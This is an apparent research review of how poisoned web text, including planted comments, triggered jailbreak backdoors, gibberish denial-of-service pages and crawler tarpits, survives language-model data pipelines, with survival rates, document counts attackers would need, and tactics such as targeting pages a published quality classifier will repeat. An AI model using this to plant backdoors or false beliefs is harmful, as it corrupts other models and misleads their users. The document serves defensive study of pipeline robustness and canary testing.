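| Shorter paragraphs | 0.3% | 17.9% |
| Common words such as "the" removed | 4.2% | 49.2% |
| 60 links on each page instead of 5 | 91.9% | 28.6% |

A tarpit's author could raise a page's chance of passing FineWeb's filters from about one in six to nine in ten by ending each paragraph with a full stop, although the text was equally meaningless in every version. DCLM-Baseline's pipeline kept only 4.4% of the pages with shorter paragraphs, which FineWeb's filters almost always rejected, and none of the pages in any other version.

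## Whether any protection lasts as pipelines change

Each survival rate measured so far applies to one pipeline at one time. Developers change their pipelines to get better models, and they have little reason to check whether a change lets more poison through. Rewriting web pages with a language model removes nearly all gibberish but leaves most planted opinions. Looser filters would let through more of both, and training repeatedly on the highest-scoring pages increases the model's exposure to any fluent poison among them.

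### Rewriting pages with a language model

Some developers have a language model rephrase web text before they train on it. One method, WRAP (Web Rephrase Augmented Pre-training), uses the model to rewrite noisy pages in a cleaner style, such as Wikipedia's.

Graf and colleagues tested how this affects the four attacks from *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They added poison to pages that had passed the quality filters and split the text into paragraphs of at most 225 words. They then instructed GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase each paragraph separately in high-quality English like Wikipedia's, and joined the results.

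| Attack | Documents | What had to survive | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | 257 | The trigger and the garbled characters | 1.2% |
| Context extraction | 310 | The prompt, repeated word for word after the trigger | 1.0% |
| Jailbreaking | 300 | The trigger | 6.7% |
| Jailbreaking | the same 300 | The harmful answer | 70.0% |
| Belief manipulation | 300 | The claim that one option is better | 65.3% |

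Paraphrasing changes a text's wording but keeps its meaning, so a faithful rewriter has to keep a planted claim that Citroen is better than Renault. It has no reason to keep a string of random characters, which has no meaning. A rewriter aiming for good prose will also tend to drop a repeated prompt or word the two copies differently, and either change spoils an attack that teaches exact copying. The trigger for the jailbreaking attack, "cfnm", looks like a typing error, so a rewriter may remove it. Without the trigger, a jailbreaking document is just a harmful question with a harmful answer, which may still be bad for the model but no longer plants a backdoor.

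The 1.2% survival rate is based on only three surviving documents, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 3.4%. At the measured rate, an attacker would need about 21,000 gibberish documents in the filtered corpus for 250 to survive rewriting. An attacker planting product recommendations would need only about 1.5 times as many documents as without rewriting.

The results for gibberish and repeated prompts also depend on the trigger, because both tests required the trigger to survive. A trigger that is part of the text's meaning might survive much more often. Hu and colleagues planted their agent backdoor with prose that stated the rule as a fact, and a careful paraphrase should preserve that fact. The other triggers that Graf and colleagues tried survived no more often than "cfnm", so a trigger based on meaning would need its own test.

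The 65.3% figure has no counterpart for genuine comments. If rewriting also loses a third of the opinions in those, the poisoned share of opinions stays the same. The planted claims were also preferences, not factual errors, so the test doesn't show whether a model that can state the height of Mont Blanc would correct a wrong height when rewriting.

Rewriting may weaken some of the claims it keeps by removing their question-and-answer format. That format survived in 34.3% of the belief documents, about half of those in which the claim survived. In Graf and colleagues' training runs, poison without labels had no visible effect on the largest model after instruction tuning.

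Some pipelines also rewrite web text as questions. Ettinger and colleagues followed Olmo 3's main pretraining with a shorter stage on 100 billion selected tokens. Of these, 5.9% were multiple-choice questions that GPT-4o-mini had written from Reddit posts and comments, and another 3% were questions that a different model had written from Wikipedia passages. This process could turn a false comment into an exam question with the false answer marked correct. The team used only academically relevant Reddit forums, which limits where an attacker can post but does not check whether the comments are true.

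Rewriting also fails to protect a model if the developer trains on the original page alongside the rewritten one, because the original still contains the gibberish.

### Looser filters

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) asked whether developers with enough computing power need filters at all. They drew random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens from a 240-trillion-token archive of Common Crawl text collected before 2023. On the smallest sample, they compared training on the full sample with training on what each of five filters kept.

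| Filter | Share of tokens kept |
|---|---|
| At least two common English words, such as "the" | 50.4% |
| Repetition limits | 45.3% |
| English-language check | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb (the three above and similar rules) | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline (RefinedWeb plus deduplication and a quality classifier) | 2.1% |

The researchers varied model size and training length, repeating the data where necessary, and looked for the lowest loss each dataset could reach on three collections of cleaner text. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better with most of the filters. Models with 330 million or more parameters eventually did best on the unfiltered text. DCLM-Baseline was at a disadvantage because it kept only 2.1% of the sample, about 14 million tokens, but it still did worse than the unfiltered text when it had 100 million.

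Unfiltered text gains its advantage only after a lot of computation. A model with 1 billion parameters needed about one pass through the 670-million-token sample before unfiltered text beat text filtered with RefinedWeb's rules, and about ten passes through the 10-billion-token sample. Extrapolating to the whole archive, Mohri and colleagues predict that training without filters would overtake training with them at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. That is about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current training runs and ten times a forecast for 2030. They expect filtering to remain important for developers with less computing power.

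They also note that they tested only one standard type of model, without post-training, and that their archive probably contains little AI-generated text. Their samples also contain far fewer duplicates than the full archive. A 670-million-token sample is about 1/360,000 of the archive, so even if an attacker planted 10,000 poisoned pages, the sample would usually contain none of them. The experiment therefore couldn't have shown what happens when an attacker's duplicates return to the training data along with everyone else's.

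Quality filters have already begun to loosen somewhat. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes tests in which Reflection varied how much of its English web text it kept. Keeping the top 15% by quality worked best at the smallest scale, and keeping the top 30% worked best at the largest. The team kept 45% for the final model, which trained for much longer.

Reflection also stopped applying the usual heuristic rules to technical pages. It calculated that these rules would have removed 80% to 88% of the text it wanted to keep from web pages on mathematics, code and science, about 1.8 trillion tokens. It wrote separate rules for each subject and used no quality classifier on mathematics pages.

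Relaxing a filter could remove a protection that nobody planned. In the test of Poison Fountain's output on FineWeb's filters, a single Gopher rule about words without letters accounted for almost all the removals, and it removed an even larger share of genuine documentation. A developer who relaxes that rule to recover the documentation would also let in Poison Fountain's imitations of it. The model's scores would probably improve, and the developer could not tell from them that poisoned documents were getting through.

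### What dropping the filters would do to poison

In Graf and colleagues' simulation, 5.5% of the pages whose planted comments were extracted passed the filters. Without filters, all of these pages would pass, and to get 250 planted comments into the corpus, an attacker would need about 350 successful posts on pages with comments instead of about 6,300.

The share of poison would rise much less, because clean pages would return too. Planted comments had a relative survival of about 0.76, so dropping the filters would raise their share by only about a third. The increase would be far larger for nonsense: FineWeb's filters kept pages from the Nepenthes crawler trap at about 9% of the rate for ordinary English pages, so without those filters the trap's share of English text would be about eleven times higher.

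Mohri and colleagues also deliberately added junk, some of it invented words made from random letters and some of it real pages with the words shuffled. A 330-million-parameter model trained for long enough did better with the shuffled pages than without them, except at the largest dose, which was eight times the size of the original sample. At that dose, the model was still improving when training stopped. The harm from invented words shrank as models grew. Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large model can distinguish junk from ordinary text and learn from each separately.

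This is good news for a model's average quality, but a backdoor also depends on the model treating some text differently, which would not show up in the loss on ordinary text.

Mohri and colleagues expect a model to learn a fluent falsehood, such as "The capital of France is Copenhagen," if the falsehood appears often enough in its training data. They argue that such text is rare. When they had GPT-5 mini judge Common Crawl pages related to exam questions in four subjects, pages that supported the correct answer outnumbered those that contradicted it by at least 12 to 1. But that ratio reflects errors people happened to publish on common subjects, and an attacker can choose a question that few pages discuss.

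Their paper includes a simple theory of when a filter helps. Suppose a model answers a question in proportion to what similar training texts say, and a share p of those texts is right. If R is the relative survival of the false texts compared with the true ones, then after filtering

P(right answer) = p / (p + (1 − p) × R)

With p at 90%, a filter with R = 0.76 raises the chance of a right answer to 92%, while one with R = 1.5 lowers it to 86%. Real models don't average their sources this neatly, but the formula shows why looser filtering isn't always worse, since dropping a filter that favours polished falsehoods would make right answers more likely.

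### Repeating the pages that score highest

Ettinger and colleagues repeated Olmo 3's best pages up to seven times in training. They sorted the pages on each topic into 20 quality tiers and drew a curve that sets how often the model trains on each tier. In the example they publish, the top 5% reach the maximum of seven. They removed duplicates aggressively beforehand so that they could choose which pages to repeat. (Rehydration also repeats pages, but according to how many copies the web contained.)

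Repetition can reverse a small advantage gained by filtering:

poison's relative weight = relative survival × (average repeats of poisoned pages / average repeats of clean pages)

Olmo 3's final mix contains about 4.5 trillion web tokens from 3.15 billion distinct documents. The documents average 840 tokens, so the model trained on each one about 1.7 times on average. A page in the top tier, which is repeated seven times, therefore gets about four times the average weight. If planted pages survived filtering at 0.76 times the rate of clean pages but all reached the top tier, their share of the training text would be about three times as high as before filtering.

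An attacker who posted comments at random would gain little from this, because a page's score depends mostly on the article. But Ettinger and colleagues have published their classifier, so an attacker could do better by scoring pages in advance and commenting only on those likely to be repeated.

An attacker who writes whole pages could aim for the top tier directly. The best evidence that this would work comes from a study of leaked test questions in *Gaperon*, a report on a family of French and English models. Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) took 35 questions with their answers from three standard tests for language models, hid them among almost 100,000 web documents, and ran four quality classifiers over the whole collection. The classifier behind DCLM-Baseline placed every question from two of the tests in the top 5%.

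Dolma 3's classifier was trained on similar examples, so it would probably score such pages highly too. The hidden questions were genuine and came with correct answers, but changing a single letter can make a page mark the wrong option as correct, and that would hardly affect the score.

Reflection used a milder version of the same scheme for Beam. It capped repetition at about two, with an average of about 1.5, so a top-tier page got only about a third more weight than the average kept page. This schedule was still about 10% more compute-efficient than treating all kept pages alike. Developers therefore have a reason to keep repeating their best pages, even if by much less than a factor of seven.

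*Towards Next-Generation LLM Training* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI agents assemble data pipelines from plain-language instructions, and that software keep adjusting which text a model sees during training. One method it describes gives more weight to examples with a high loss, meaning text the model still predicts poorly. Random characters always remain hard to predict, so unless a developer capped the weights, this method would favour gibberish, the text a perplexity filter is best at removing. The protection could then change during a training run.

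### Treating comments and their sources differently

Graf and colleagues suggest three ways for developers to defend against planted comments, but they did not test any of them.

The most direct change would be for text extraction to recognise comments, so that a developer could delete them or filter them separately from the article. Separate filtering would stop a long article from hiding an odd comment, and it would help where a classifier reads only the start of a page. Godey and colleagues had a large language model consider factual accuracy when rating sample pages, which is unusual. But the small classifier they trained on those ratings reads only the first 512 tokens of each page, so it misses any comment after that point.

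Most of this work is feasible because WordPress runs 85% of the pages with comments that Graf and colleagues found, and its comments have recognisable markup. However, a developer needs the original HTML to find the comments. Ettinger and colleagues reused text already extracted for DCLM-Baseline for many of their snapshots, so they would have to repeat the extraction. Deleting comments also removes useful explanations and corrections, and it doesn't remove poison from forum posts, where users write the main text, or from an attacker's own website.

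Even without a deliberate defence, changing the extraction software could change how many comments get through. The program that Graf and colleagues tested accidentally dropped 28% of them. Reflection uses a private parser designed to preserve mathematics and code that other programs drop, and outsiders can't test what it does with comments. A crawler that runs JavaScript would also collect text that Common Crawl misses, including the articles on China's Glassbridge sites.

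Graf and colleagues next suggest giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, or flagging them for checking. This is easier, because a program can look for an open form without separating the comments from the article. But it penalises the article for its comment section, and small blogs would probably suffer most. An attacker could also offset a halved weight by posting about twice as much, and one with registered accounts could avoid the penalty by posting on pages that require an account.

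The last suggestion is to compare captures of the same page over time and treat newly added user text as riskier. This could reveal a campaign if the same message appeared under many unrelated articles within a few weeks. On a single page, though, a new comment is normal, so the comparison would flag most active discussions. It would also miss comments already present at the first capture, including all comments on pages the crawler visited only once.

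The comparison also has to happen before deduplication. The Olmo 3 pipeline keeps the most recently crawled of several near-duplicates, so it would normally discard the earlier, clean version of a page and leave nothing to compare the later version with.

Ettinger and colleagues list none of these three measures among the steps for Dolma 3's web pages, and Reflection describes none of them for Beam's. The most similar measure a developer has reported is the filtering of Russian state propaganda for TildeOpen, which targets known material rather than unknown comments.

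### Planting harmless poison on purpose

A developer could also poison its own data to find out what gets through. Zhang and colleagues proposed that developers plant harmless backdoors as canaries in large training runs, at several doses. The developer would then test which backdoors worked and whether they had survived post-training. Researchers could also use the known backdoors to test detection methods.

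At least one team has planted such poison. Godey and colleagues put three harmless kinds, including invented facts and trigger sequences that make a model switch language, into the pretraining data of all their Gaperon models. The models have 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters and trained on 2 to 4 trillion tokens, compared with 260 billion tokens in the largest run by Souly and colleagues. Godey and colleagues released the models, with hundreds of checkpoints saved during training, so that other researchers can study how the poison's effects developed.

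Godey and colleagues introduced the poison at the pretraining stage, so their method tests what happens to it in training but not whether the filters would have stopped it. To test the filters as well, a developer would have to insert the canaries into the raw HTML before extraction, together with clean pages of the same length and style. Counting both after each step would show how often the canaries survive each filter compared with the clean pages. The count needs no model training, and a few thousand pages of each kind would be enough to detect a difference as large as the one in Graf and colleagues' simulation. The developer could repeat it whenever a rule changed, as it already does with its performance tests.

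Tests that plant canaries in the training run itself are harder to repeat because a large model trains only once, although a developer could test many triggers at different doses in the same run. These canaries also add a small risk because anyone who learns a trigger can activate the planted behaviour, so that behaviour has to be trivial, such as changing language. If the developer publishes the canaries, later crawls may pick them up and contaminate the next test.

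A canary also represents only attacks that someone has already thought of. A pipeline that removed every "cfnm" document could still keep a fluent page about Citroen, and a developer who tested only with the gibberish would conclude that the filters worked.
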